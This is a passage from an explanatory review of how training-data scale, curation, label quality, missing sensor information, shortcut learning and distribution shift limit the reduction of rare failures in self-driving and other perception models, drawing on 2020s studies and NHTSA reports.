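A model can also follow the recorded path more closely on average and still drive more dangerously. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested leading planners on 151 difficult scenes from another Waymo data set. People compared each planned path with an expert driver's path and judged whether it added a threat. The researchers sorted the threats into 32 types drawn from California's driver handbook.

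One planner, Poutine, had an average distance error of 2.44 metres, and 65% of its paths added a threat. Another, RAP, had a larger average error of 2.62 metres but added threats in only 51% of scenes. An error of half a metre towards an oncoming car is far more dangerous than one towards an empty lane, but both count equally in the average.

These percentages are rates of faults, not crashes. The annotators looked for every plausible threat, including possible future ones, and many of the faults were poor driving with no risk of collision. Collision threats appeared in 17% of scenes for Poutine and 9% for RAP. Annotators who were not researchers on the project agreed with each other less often than the researchers did, so some of the judgements depend on the annotator's training.

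The planners had trouble with many of the same scenes, despite their very different designs. The sets of scenes in which they added a threat overlapped by 73%. If planners with these threat rates had failed independently, the overlap would have been about 40%. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that some scenes are inherently hard. The overlap is also a reason not to use one planner as a backup for another.

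### Rare classes outside driving

Image classifiers offer a more direct way to study rarity, because researchers can count how often each concept appears in the training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) compared 34 models trained on large collections of captioned images. Accuracy on a concept rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in its training examples, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 100,000 to a million.

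Models that read medical images are similarly weak on rare conditions. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which teams trained models on 142,928 chest X-rays and had to recognise 30 kinds of finding. Most teams used methods designed to help with rare findings, such as showing the model those findings more often. Performance still fell steadily as findings became rarer, from those present in more than 10% of X-rays to those present in fewer than 0.1%.

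The teams' scores were average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every X-ray with the finding above every X-ray without it. Part of the decline comes from the measure itself, since a random ranking also scores lower on a rare finding than on a common one. The best team's overall score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 when Dong and colleagues resized and shifted the images by 10% and added noise to about half of them, changes that would hardly affect a radiologist's reading.

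The competition compared rare and common findings at a single amount of data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), Ilse, Sharma and colleagues increased the data instead. They took two existing X-ray models and continued their general training on between 30,000 and 3.5 million images from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. They then trained a classifier on top, always with the same labelled X-rays. Average precision for the better model rose with an exponent of only 0.012, so 117 times the data improved it by about 6%. These are some of the results for individual findings:

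| Finding | Share of X-rays | Original public model | After training on 3.5 million X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | 14.3% | 0.736 | 0.749 |
| Fluid around the lung | 10.4% | 0.844 | 0.854 |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 0.451 | 0.518 |
| Hernia | 0.8% | 0.651 | 0.686 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 0.35% | 0.163 | 0.202 |

The rarer findings in this table gained more than the common ones, but most of them remained far from reliable. Rarity wasn't the only factor, since the model found hernias more reliably than rib fractures, which are nearly three times as common. Ilse and colleagues attribute some of the low scores to wrong labels, which more images would not correct. The experiment also kept the labelled data fixed, so it may have understated the benefit of adding examples of each finding. The weaker model scored lower on a small set of X-rays from elsewhere after training on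 the Mayo Clinic's images than before, so more data from one hospital doesn't always help at another.

Aviation data sets are too small to show much about rare failures. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) describes a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its developers trained it on 6,730 real images from 230 approaches to 95 airports and tested it on 38 approaches to ten other airports. Even if the system made no mistakes on those 38, its true failure rate could be as high as one approach in 13, at 95% confidence. Artificial images can cover more runways and views. For *LARD 2.0* (2026), researchers used each source of virtual terrain to generate about 30 views per runway for nearly 980 runways, and kept about half of the airports for testing. But views of the same runway are not independent examples of what can go wrong during a landing.

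Experiments on robots and on driving also suggest that variety matters more than the number of examples. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found that robot performance improved almost as a power law as they added more environments and objects to the training data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) enlarged a driving data set eightfold with altered copies of existing scenes, but the model improved less than the scaling law predicted. The paper attributes this to the copies being too similar to the originals.

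### Easy questions and consistent answers

General models that work with both text and images have learned from far more data than any X-ray or driving model described here. Their average scores are very high, but they still make isolated mistakes that are hard to predict. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 such models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model had to answer each variant correctly four times, making 16 correct answers.

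The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of the groups on average. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and passed 92.4% of groups. Its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. If they had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of groups. Four tries at the same question gave it a 97.9% chance of at least one correct answer, barely higher than with one try, so asking the same model again is a very poor backup.

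A failure on one variant only weakly predicted failures on the others. For the 12 best models, most groups with any mistakes had them on only one of the four variants. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, while the other three variants caused few problems. This suggests that a driving model's success on three versions of a dangerous scene may be little evidence that it will handle a fourth, and that another company's model may fail on the same version.

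Perception errors, often misjudged positions or miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning before answering did little to help with vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of groups it passed from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and following rules, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

These models fail less often in everyday use than the scores suggest, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. People working alone answered only 91% of the original questions correctly, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person. The failure rate fell from 16.6% of the groups for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the comparison doesn't show whether more data, better training or some other change caused the drop.

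### How far the measurements reach

The experiments that increased data or computing power cover similar ranges:

| Experiment | What grew | Orders of magnitude | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Hours of driving | 2.7 | Average error, and departures from the road in two simple simulations |
| Waymo | Computing power, with data and model size | Just over 2 | Average error, and failed simulations, including overly slow or hasty driving |
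| Imitation on public scenes | Scenes | 2.9 | Common failures in simulation |
| Practice on public scenes | Scenes, and simulated practice | 2 for scenes, 1 for practice | Common failures in simulation |
| Chest X-rays | Images for general training | 2.1 | Average precision, overall and for each finding |

Collisions and road departures are dangerous, but they were not rare in these simulations. The tests on difficult driving scenes and easy questions targeted specific weaknesses but did not vary the amount of training data. None of this work measured how more data affects failures that occur once in a million hours.

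The errors also fell much less than safety would require. NVIDIA's miss rate fell about 2.5-fold across the full range of data, whereas the lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues tested would have to improve about 2.4 million-fold to meet their target. The model that learned by practice had a quarter as many collisions with 100 times as many scenes, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. If that trend continued without a floor, a thousandfold reduction would take about 10 billion times as many scenes. The model's 2.3% collision rate in nine-second scenes means about nine collisions an hour, so even after that reduction it would crash about once every 110 hours. Commercial driverless cars already crash far less often than that, so a network with about a million parameters is a poor guide to how safe a company's car can be. Steady improvement over a hundredfold increase in data is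 also little evidence of what would happen with much larger increases.

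## How much can careful selection speed this up?

In most of these experiments, researchers added more data of much the same kind. A developer with a large fleet can instead look for the scenes that would improve its model most and train on those. Developers usually do this in a repeating cycle, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls a data engine or data flywheel.

### The collection loop

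Suppose a car passes a motorcyclist who is lying in the road after a fall, and its detector doesn't recognise the rider. The loop starts with a trigger, a rule that saves a clip when something unusual happens, such as hard braking. Waymo also uses an AI model called the Critic, which looks for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week.

A trigger can easily miss the scene. One that looks for hard braking won't fire if the driver saw the rider early and steered gently around them. A rule that saves clips of people on the road will also miss it if it relies on the detector that failed to recognise the rider.

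Once engineers know about one such scene, they search the archive for others. According to *SMc2f* (2026), a single vehicle can generate terabytes of data per hour, too much for people to look through, so developers are moving towards searching with plain-language descriptions. These searches can go wrong because a street scene contains so many things. *VLMine* (2024) used one AI model to describe images and another to pick out keywords, then looked for images with uncommon keywords. It had to discard words such as "dish" that were unrelated to its targets, vehicles and pedestrians. A search may also find only riders who look like the first one, and miss a rider in dark clothing at night.

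People or models then label the clips. Automatic labels are cheap, but they tend to be worst for rare objects, which matter most here. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) found that a Waymo detector trained largely on automatic labels did as well on ordinary vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels. On large vehicles, which are rarer, its average precision was 0.44, compared with 0.60 for the detector trained on human labels. In the system that *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes, people correct the automatic labels, and the corrections improve both the labelling model and the driving data.

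The developer then retrains the model, which may not fix the problem, as Waymo's difficulty with school buses suggests. Testers try the new model on old and new cases. If their clips of fallen riders came from the same search as the training clips, a good result shows only that the model handles riders the search can find. Testers can also miss failures if they use a poor measure. Sun and colleagues found that, of the tenth of planned paths that scored best on a measure based on human ratings, 40% still added a threat.

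The new model drives differently from the old one, so after release it may get into situations that the old one avoided. Triggers designed around the old model's mistakes may miss the new model's mistakes. Engineers also can't make a real event happen again to check a fix. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists weak reproducibility as a drawback of Tesla's approach, which relies on events that its fleet happens to encounter.

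### How many examples the loop finds

The expected number of examples of a hazard is

miles driven × hazard rate per mile × share that the trigger catches

If a hazard occurs once in a billion miles, a fleet that drives 10 billion miles will encounter it about 10 times. A trigger that catches one in ten of these cases will supply one example on average, with a 37% chance of supplying none. If the network needs 100 examples, the fleet would have to drive a trillion miles, about as far as everyone in the United States drives in four months. Even a perfect trigger would only reduce this to 100 billion miles, because it can't catch more cases than the fleet encounters.

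False alarms also limit the process. If the trigger also saves one ordinary mile in a thousand, someone has to find that single example among 10 million saved miles of ordinary driving.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for this kind of filtering. It describes how Waymo built the collection of difficult scenes from which Sun and colleagues drew their test. The company sorted its driving logs into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. Most categories had specific criteria, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a uniformed person directing traffic. Software applied these criteria using automatic labels for objects, their movements and the road layout. For one category, Waymo used Google's Gemini model to search the database for unusual objects.

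In a case study, Xu and colleagues applied the process to 6,391,012 miles of driving. The automatic stage kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed these and kept about 30%, which left 0.03% of the original miles. The published data set contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long.

If the same filter ran on 10 billion miles, it would send reviewers about 10.8 million miles. At a minute per mile, checking them would take one person about 90 years of full-time work. A large company could afford that, but a looser filter that caught more hazards would also send reviewers more ordinary driving.

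The scenes are also less rare than the failures that largely determine whether a system meets a safety target. A share of 0.03% is about one mile in 3,000, so a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would drive about four such miles. A hazard that occurs once in a billion miles would have had only a 0.6% chance of appearing in the 6.4 million miles that Waymo searched.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on these scenes helped. They measured how closely a model's planned path matched paths that people had rated from 0 to 10. Training on the data set raised a simple model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several possible paths raised it to 7.39. But the training set contained only 2,037 segments, so the result doesn't show what a larger collection of rare scenes could do.

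### Uncertain, hard and rare examples

In active learning, the model helps choose its own training data. Developers run it on unlabelled recordings, pick the images for which its predictions seem least certain and pay people to label them. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) describe such a system at NVIDIA in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*. They trained six detectors on the same 100,000 images and selected another 200,000 on which the detectors disagreed most. A detector trained on the enlarged set scored 75.3 out of 100 for average precision, compared with 73.4 when the extra images were chosen at random and 68.0 when they were the ones with the least disagreement.

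The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of active learning, because the images it chose were more crowded and would cost more to label. They produced 4.77 million labelled boxes, compared with 3.70 million for random images. Picking the most uncertain images can also waste effort on near-copies, since successive video frames get similar scores. In a smaller test, Haussmann and colleagues got better results by choosing images that were varied as well as uncertain.

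Selecting data by the model's uncertainty has worked less well for systems that plan a path. *ActiveAD* (2024) reports that traditional active learning had no significant advantage over random selection. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing clips by the planner's uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random. One possible reason is that a planner may be unsure because several paths are reasonable, and more data won't remove that uncertainty.

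Jiang and colleagues explain the problem by separating hard examples from rare ones. A car 100 metres away and half-hidden by a lorry is hard to detect because the lidar barely records it, so more examples of such cars add little. An oddly shaped trailer nearby may be clearly visible, and the detector misses it only because the training data contains few like it.

To find rare objects, the researchers measured how unusual each one looked to the detector, based on its internal description of the object. They started with a detector trained on a tenth of a public Waymo data set, then chose another 3% of the remaining vehicles for people to label. Vehicles longer than 7 metres stood in for rare ones. These are some of the results, where 1 is a perfect score:

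| How the extra vehicles were chosen | Average precision, ordinary vehicles | Average precision, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| Those the detector got wrong or was unsure of | 0.875 | 0.341 |
| Those that looked largest | 0.871 | 0.498 |
| Those that looked most unusual | 0.888 | 0.483 |

Choosing the detector's actual mistakes did no better than choosing at random, even though the researchers used the correct answers to find them. Developers whose trigger only saves failures may therefore see no benefit over random selection. Searching for unusual vehicles did much better. When Jiang and colleagues combined this search with a stronger automatic labeller and had people label 6% of the remaining vehicles instead of 3%, the detector matched one trained entirely on human labels, for both ordinary and large vehicles.

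But vehicles longer than 7 metres make up nearly 4% of all vehicles, so only a small data set would have few of them. Some of the most unusual objects also turned out to be labelling mistakes. A developer would have to check for these, although finding them is useful in itself.

### Weighting by risk

A developer can also choose data according to how much a mistake would matter. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, tried this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and then climbs or descends to avoid them. For each situation *s*, they calculated a weight:

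w(s) = risk if the detector makes its worst error − risk if it makes no error

If the aircraft can no longer avoid a collision, detecting the other aircraft makes no difference, so the weight is low. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to avoid the collision. The researchers generated more training images of situations with high weights. In some versions, they also added a penalty for risky errors to the training loss.

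They then simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft did nothing. Choosing the detector's training images by risk led to 33% fewer near-collisions than spreading them evenly. Adding the penalty brought the reduction to 37%, while the penalty alone helped only slightly.

This is useful, but a thousandfold reduction in failures would take about 15 successive improvements of that size. The method also requires a model of how each error leads to harm, which is easier to build for two aircraft flying in straight lines than for a busy junction. And the researchers didn't count false alarms as a risk, so the results don't show whether the safer detectors would cause more unnecessary manoeuvres.

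### Learning to recover from mistakes

Recordings of careful drivers lack examples of recovering from mistakes. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, supplies these examples. Developers let the model drive and ask an expert what it should have done in each situation it got into. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat.

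The possible gain is large because errors can compound. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path. If it can't recover, one early mistake may lead to mistakes for the rest of the drive, and the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²ε. If it has learned to recover quickly, the number grows only in proportion to *T*ε. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the worst cases differ by a factor of about a thousand.

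DAgger teaches a model to recover from its own errors, but it doesn't help the model recognise a fallen rider unless one appears while the model is driving. Collecting the data can also be dangerous, because a partly trained model has to make mistakes first. The National Academies committee describes a similar approach, in which people operate the system first and early controllers then collect more varied data, but notes that doing this safely may require special test ranges or realistic simulations. A supervised fleet collects some of the same data whenever a driver takes over to correct a mistake.

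### Generating hazards that nobody has recorded

A simulator can generate a thousand examples of a fallen rider in an afternoon. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, a learned simulator that generates what happens next in response to the car's actions. NVIDIA's Cosmos and the British company Wayve's GAIA are also world models. Waymo considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road, and says that simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. It gives no figures for how many real hazards it has anticipated this way.

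Simulation can supply new combinations of familiar things. If a developer has recordings of motorcyclists, wet roads and people lying down, a simulator can combine them even if no car has recorded all three at once. A generator trained on internet videos may also be able to depict things that a fleet hasn't recorded, such as floods or escaped animals. But a person or a search process still has to select the dangerous combination, and the National Academies committee warns that it can be hard to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's operating domain.

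Engineers also can't check a simulated scene against a recording if nobody has observed that scene. If a sensor responds to freezing fog in a way they don't know about, the simulator will probably get it wrong, and a model may learn to handle only the simulated version. Simulating a hazard doesn't show how often it occurs, either.

The best evidence that training on artificial images transfers to real ones comes from outside driving. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) trained image classifiers on artificial pictures and tested them on real photographs. Generating pictures for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain achieved the same accuracy on 100 kinds of object with 7.5 times fewer pictures than ordinary generation. On 1,000 kinds, it took 20 times fewer pictures and gave better accuracy. But these were objects the image generator could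 already depict well, and producing a hazard that nobody has recorded is harder.

In *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, Zhang and Du (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that a model can't expand what it is able to represent by training on data it generated itself, although another model that has learned different things can help it. The 2026 survey of driving systems recommends strictly controlling synthetic data and using it mainly to fill in rare cases and make models more robust.

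### Can selection beat a power law?

Removing repetitive data can save a lot of training. Several researchers have measured how much data a model needs to match a larger set, or a random sample:

| Source | Task | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorscher and colleagues | Classifying photographs | About 80% of the full set |
| Liu and colleagues | Planning a path | 60% of the full set |
| *ActiveAD* | Planning a path | 30% of the full set |
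| Dimlioglu and colleagues | Planning a path | 15% to 38% of a random sample |

The second row comes from *Are All Data Necessary?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which found that a planner drove just as well in simulation after losing up to 40% of its training data. All these gains are small compared with the increases in data that a heavy tail may require. If error above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.4, as NVIDIA's driving experiments suggested, making data five times as effective would roughly halve that error.

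*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger claim, that careful selection can make error fall faster than a power law. The paper studied a perceptron, a very simple model that separates two classes of input with a flat boundary. Its error falls as 1/n when it trains on n random examples. If it instead trains only on the examples closest to the correct boundary, and the fraction kept shrinks as the original collection grows, its error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Neural networks that classified images also improved faster than a power law.

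For a driving fleet, the error falls exponentially with the amount of data the developer trains on, not with the amount the fleet has to collect. To achieve this, the developer must keep a shrinking share of a growing collection. If the developer always keeps the hardest 1% of examples, the error eventually goes back to following the original power law.

The ranking of examples must also be extremely good. In the perceptron model, the ranking comes from a preliminary model whose boundary differs from the correct one by some angle. If the angle is 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Sorscher and colleagues tested ten ranking methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and most performed poorly.

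Later work disagrees about the larger claim. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example separately stop working well when they keep about 30% of the data or less, so they can't beat the power law. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of ways to choose small training sets, still concludes that good pruning can improve the exponent.

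Zhang and Du argue theoretically that a fixed selection rule can't improve the exponent. They assume the rule can make any kind of example more common by at most some fixed factor. Such a rule may speed up learning for a while, but the model eventually reaches patterns so rare that the fixed factor isn't enough. A rule that keeps changing could do better. If it always selected only examples of patterns the model had not yet learned, the model could in theory learn 100 patterns in the time it would otherwise take to learn 10, on one plausible assumption about how quickly the patterns become weaker. Nobody can build this ideal rule, but a collection loop that targets the latest model's failures roughly approximates it.

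Dimlioglu and colleagues developed MOSAIC, a method for selecting driving clips to train a planner. It divides the clips into groups, for example by city, and uses small training runs to estimate how quickly each group improves the planner's overall driving score. It then repeatedly adds a clip from the group expected to help most. In one experiment it chose clips from Boston and Singapore first, then Pittsburgh, and used Las Vegas only when more clips from the other cities would add little.

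The table shows how much data each method needed, as a multiple of what random selection needed for the same score:

| Method | 250 random clips | 1,000 random clips | 4,000 random clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain clips | 14.58 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| Most varied clips | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Chameleon, an earlier way of mixing groups | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| MOSAIC | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If selection improved the exponent, its advantage should grow with the amount of data. Doubling the exponent, for instance, would make these multiples fall fourfold between the first column and the last. MOSAIC's multiple stayed nearly level, which is consistent with a constant saving. Chameleon's did fall, but it started with almost no advantage, and its advantage never matched MOSAIC's. The amounts of data tested span only a sixteenfold range, and the clips came from a limited pool, so the experiment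 can't settle whether selection improves the exponent.

Developers can't select a hazard that their fleet has never met. Under the *a* = 2 power law, failures from unseen hazards fall only as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of miles driven, whatever the developer does with the recordings. If rarer hazards need more examples, failures might fall only as n^(−0.25). A developer who found every rare clip and gave it enough weight in training might restore the n^(−0.5) rate. That would be a very large gain, but nobody seems to have measured it in a driving fleet. So far, the gains from selection in driving look like constant factors.

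### Does better performance on rare cases cost accuracy on common ones?

Selecting unusual examples doesn't have to make a model worse on ordinary ones. When Jiang and colleagues selected unusual vehicles, their detector improved on ordinary vehicles too. With MOSAIC, the planner improved on all nine parts of the driving score after it received the extra clips. In both cases, the researchers added the selected examples to an existing set of ordinary ones.

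Cruder selection can make a model worse. Selecting the vehicles that looked largest gave the detector a slightly lower score on ordinary vehicles than random selection did. Sorscher and colleagues found that every pruning method they tested made common classes even more dominant, which reduced accuracy, so they had to force the classes closer to balance.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) shows mathematically that keeping only hard examples works best when data are plentiful and the labels are good. With little data or poor labels, it is usually better to keep everything. The paper also compares published results from a mathematics competition. A language model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen solutions answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.2% for one trained on 114,000 solutions. On the hardest questions, however, a model trained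 on 1,000 examples scored 28.4%, while one trained on a million scored 64.9%. If driving is similar, a small curated set could improve average performance without solving the most difficult scenes.

None of these tests could detect a very small drop in performance on ordinary driving, which might still matter. Suppose retraining eliminates a kind of failure that used to happen once per million miles, but causes one extra failure in every 10 million ordinary encounters. If the car has 100 ordinary encounters per mile, the update prevents one failure per million miles and adds ten. To detect the added failures, testers would need tens of millions of ordinary encounters, as well as their collection of rare ones.

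## Which failures would remain however much data were added?

More or better-chosen data can prevent a failure only if a lack of suitable examples caused it. The National Academies committee divides a model's uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from sources such as sensor noise, annotators' mistakes and parts of the scene that no sensor recorded, and it remains however much similar data a developer adds. A model may also fail because it learned a rule that works only in its training data, or because the world changed after the developer collected that data.

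### Wrong labels

Suppose annotators sort 10,000 image patches into "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" and get 100 of them wrong. A perfect detector would disagree with 100 labels and appear to have an error rate of 1%, while a detector that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would appear perfect. Whatever a detector scores against these labels, it may have made at least 100 mistakes, so nobody could use the labels to show that its error rate was below 1%.

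Well-known driving data sets have errors of this size or larger. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard image collections, with at least 11 people judging what each object was. Among clear objects at least 40 pixels high in one of them, a widely used set of street scenes called KITTI, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original number. Of the original labels, 5.5% were badly placed and 1.2% named the wrong kind of object. Experts who checked a sample found that even the new labels missed 11.6% of all visible objects, including tiny ones.

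If the mistakes are random, they do little harm in training. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give a standard result for yes-or-no labels. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of what the image shows, then *n* examples are worth about

n × (1 − 2η)²

correctly labelled ones. With 1% of labels wrong, the developer loses the equivalent of 4% of the data, and with 10% wrong, 36%. More data can make up for either. Random mistakes push the network's parameters in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels keep pushing the same way. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a network classified over 90% of images correctly despite having 100 randomly labelled examples for every original one.

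Labelling errors matter more when the hazard is rare. If one image in a million shows a fallen rider, and an automatic labeller wrongly reports a fallen rider in one of every 100,000 images, about ten out of every 11 images labelled "fallen rider" in the training data would show something else. People would therefore have to check those labels.

Systematic mistakes are worse because they all bias the network in the same direction. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in lidar data. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car on a motorway can move 3 metres in that time. Annotators had apparently fitted boxes to points recorded at one moment in the scan, but the data sets timestamped the boxes at another. In 30 sequences from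 three data sets, some boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the vehicle's actual position at the stated time. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and tended to grow with speed. A detector trained on a billion such boxes would probably still learn to misplace fast vehicles.

Detectors can also learn to ignore what annotators leave out. When Penquitt and colleagues tested a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, it scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels but only 27.3 against new ones. The score of a general detector not tuned to KITTI rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because KITTI's creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled, but it shows how closely a model can follow the labelling practices in its training data. Larger models may follow them even more closely. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine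 Learning Benchmarks* (2021), larger models matched the incorrect labels in standard test sets more often than smaller ones did, and gave the correct answer for those examples less often.

Developers can look for wrong labels by checking the cases where a model disagrees with the label. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) for 15 sets of test questions that many researchers regarded as solved. On most of them, faulty questions and answers accounted for more than half of the language models' apparent failures, but the rest included real failures. The method can't find a wrong label that every model agrees with, so it works best on random mistakes.

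Searches for label errors in street images have the same weakness. An earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrians were unlabelled or badly located, and that automatic methods overlooked up to 66% of these errors. Removing suspicious examples automatically is riskier. *Step-E* (2025) describes a method that drops the examples that are hardest for a network to fit, and warns that it could discard rare patterns while keeping systematic errors that are easy to learn. In driving data, such a method might discard images of a fallen rider and keep misplaced boxes.

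Better labels remove this cause. Justo Miro and colleagues corrected many boxes by estimating how each vehicle had moved during the scan. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) lists ambiguous instructions among 18 recurring problems, and clearer instructions would prevent other systematic errors. But careful labelling is slow. The validated pedestrian labels for KITTI took nearly four minutes of work per box, so a developer would probably reserve that effort for test data and rare clips. Some labels need no annotator. A car that predicts another vehicle's path can record the actual path within seconds, provided it detected the vehicle.

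### Information the sensor did not record

Imagine a street where a child steps out from behind one parked van in 10,000, and the camera image looks the same whether or not a child is there. From a large enough archive, a model can learn that the probability is 1 in 10,000. It can't learn which van hides the child. For each recording *x*, the best it can do is choose the likelier answer, so its lowest possible error rate is

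average over x of min(P(child | x), P(no child | x))

which here is 0.0001. More recordings give a better estimate of the probabilities, but they don't change them. Part of the error floor in NVIDIA's driving experiments may have this cause, since the model there saw only one image at a time.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a possible case on real roads. Tesla's driver-assistance software relies only on cameras, and the regulator identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla's replies to the regulator included further crashes in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the part of the software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.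 The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

Tesla says it has eliminated the glare problem by having its software count photons directly. If so, the cameras had recorded enough information, but the earlier processing lost it. Software can't recover information about a vehicle that thick dust hides from the camera completely.

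It is often hard to tell missing information from poor training. In the track tests reported by Kidd and Spivey (2024) in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, the Mazda reduced its speed on an unlit road by 30% for a dummy pedestrian in black when it used low beams and by 68% when it used high beams. The extra light gave the camera more information, and the braking improved. But the Mazda did not slow at all for a dummy in reflective strips, which should be easier to see. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software too brittle. A developer could check by showing the camera's recording to a person. If the person can see the pedestrian, the information is there and better training might help.

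When one sensor misses information, another may supply it. Radar can detect a vehicle through dust that blinds a camera, but neither can detect a child behind a van. When no sensor can supply the information, the car can still drive in a way that makes it matter less. The National Academies committee recommends that a car slow down when it can't identify something ahead, and perhaps turn up its headlights. A car that passed every parked van at walking pace would rarely hit a child, but few passengers would accept such slow driving.

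### Shortcuts

A model may learn to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in the hazardous situation. This is called shortcut learning. Examples include the classifier that used snow to recognise bears and the detector in Koopman's example that missed people in yellow clothing. The detector's training data lacked people in yellow coats, so it apparently learned that anything yellow was a road sign. Ansys, an engineering software company, describes what may be the same failure, in which a system that reliably detected pedestrians along a city street missed a construction worker because its training data contained no neon yellow vests.

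With ten times as many recordings from the same conditions, a model could use colour as a shortcut to tell people from signs just as well. Unlike missing information, a known shortcut like this can usually be removed by selecting better data. The developer can add recordings of people in yellow clothing until colour no longer separates people from signs.

High-visibility clothing can stop some cars now on sale from detecting pedestrians at night. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that cars avoided a dummy in 60% of night tests, compared with none in similar tests in 2019. High-visibility clothing did no harm by day. At night it helped some cars, but others failed to detect the dummy at all. Colour alone can't explain this, because the clothing was the same by day. Headlight glare from the reflective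 material may have overloaded the camera, or a detector trained on few such pedestrians at night may have classified the dummy as a sign. Only the second explanation would be a shortcut, and the tests don't show which is correct.

Shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to find. Engineers can alter details that should not matter, such as the background of an image, and see whether the output changes. Recolouring the coats in a thousand test images would have exposed the yellow problem, but someone would first have had to suspect that coat colour mattered. Other tools show which parts of an image led to a decision. The National Academies committee compares them to debuggers for data, but says they are labour-intensive and that more scalable methods are needed. Some training methods are designed to learn only causal relationships, but they often need controlled experiments, which may be difficult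 to carry out in a safety-critical system.

### Changes after the data were collected

A model can be right about every situation its developer recorded and still fail because the world it meets is different. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish several kinds of change, to which the National Academies committee adds a change in how common each situation is:

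| What changes | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the recording | Fog, or a faulty camera | Cleaning up the image, or a backup sensor |
| How a known kind of object looks or behaves | People in winter clothes, or an overturned truck | New examples, or features that change less, such as faces |
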